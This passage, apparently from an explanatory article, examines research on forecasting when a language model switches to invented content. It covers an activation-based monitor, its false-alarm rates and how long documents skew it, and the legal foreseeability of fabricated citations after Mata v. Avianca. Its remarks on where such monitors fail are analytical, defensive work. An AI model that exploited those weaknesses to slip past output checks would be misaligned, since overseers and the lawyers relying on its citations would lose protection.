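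Documents create a separate difficulty because the formula averages over the whole conversation. If a user asks a 100-token question about a 5,000-token article, the article makes up 98% of the tokens in that average. An article that quotes false claims to refute them could push the average towards D before the model starts its response.

A noisy monitor can still be useful as a first filter. In the example with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the program could pass the 1,080 flagged replies to a slower check, such as a second small model that reads the text. The slower check would process 89% fewer replies, but 10 of the 100 undesired replies would never reach it. It is unknown whether the formula is the best choice for such a filter, because Johnson and Huo compared it with a constant guess and not with an ordinary classifier trained on the same activations. Classifiers have the same trade-off,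 and Anthropic's September card acknowledges that its live classifiers still block some harmless uses.

The forecasts also come from models without safety training, and a current phone model may behave differently. Johnson and Huo accept that training could separate B and D so far that the condition for a delayed switch no longer holds, but they argue that a new subject or a hostile prompt could restore that condition. Both claims are plausible, so someone has to measure each new model before relying on its alarms.

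### Whether a predictable switch is legally foreseeable

Huo and Johnson conclude that many AI failures are a "foreseeable engineering risk" and not inherently unpredictable, which has consequences for how courts assess harm. With two co-authors, they develop the legal side of this argument for lawyers who use AI in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge sanctioned them in 2023. Lawyers in such cases have often said they did not know the software could make things up.

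The argument is that a lawyer who files AI output without checking it can't excuse invented citations as an unimaginable accident. Such citations can result from a calculable threshold inside the model, so they are a foreseeable consequence of its design, and a competent lawyer must understand the foreseeable risks of the tools they use.

Restrepo and colleagues connect this to several duties in the American Bar Association's model rules. Competence includes knowing how a tool can fail. Diligence requires checking every citation, because several correct pages may come before an invented case and a spot check would miss it. Supervising lawyers must make sure their staff do the same. The duty of candour to the court applies later, when a lawyer learns that a citation is false, or has strong reason to suspect it, and still relies on it.

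Restrepo and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a simplified attention head. The prompt contains facts (A) and an unsettled legal question (C), in the order ACCA. The head produces two more units of fact, then six of correct law (B), then an invented case (D). They argue that the unsettled question draws the model towards fabrication, and conclude that such tools are least reliable when lawyers most need them.

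In the paper's own example, however, the vector for C favours correct law, because its dot product with B (−0.16) is higher than its dot product with D (−0.28). Without the two C units, the same head produces two units of correct law before the first invented case, instead of six. The calculation therefore doesn't show that models invent more cases on unsettled questions, though they may well do so, since there is less real law to cite. The vectors are also made up, so the example can't show that ChatGPT crossed such a threshold in *Mata*.

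Researchers have demonstrated prediction of the switch only on small models without safety training, and nobody outside the provider can calculate n\* for a commercial chatbot. A claimant therefore could not currently prove that anyone was able to foresee a particular switch in a particular reply. Calling the mechanism deterministic doesn't solve this, because every model is deterministic under greedy decoding, yet running it may still be the only reliable way to learn its output.

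But foreseeability in negligence law usually concerns the general kind of harm, not exactly when it occurs. After *Mata*, any lawyer could foresee that a chatbot might invent a case, without knowing anything about attention. Restrepo and colleagues concede much of this, writing that courts don't need their theory to sanction lawyers and that their strongest conclusion rests on existing professional duties. Sanctions also depend on the facts. In *United States v. Cohen*, the court declined to impose them because the evidence did not establish bad faith.

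A working forecast would matter more for the companies that sell AI. Courts have no settled doctrine on product liability for legal research that an AI invents, although in *Nazario v. ByteDance* a New York trial court allowed claims about an algorithm's design to go forward. If a cheap monitor could reliably predict switches, a company that chose not to install it would find its design harder to defend. A claimant would have a much weaker argument if 92% of the monitor's alarms were wrong.
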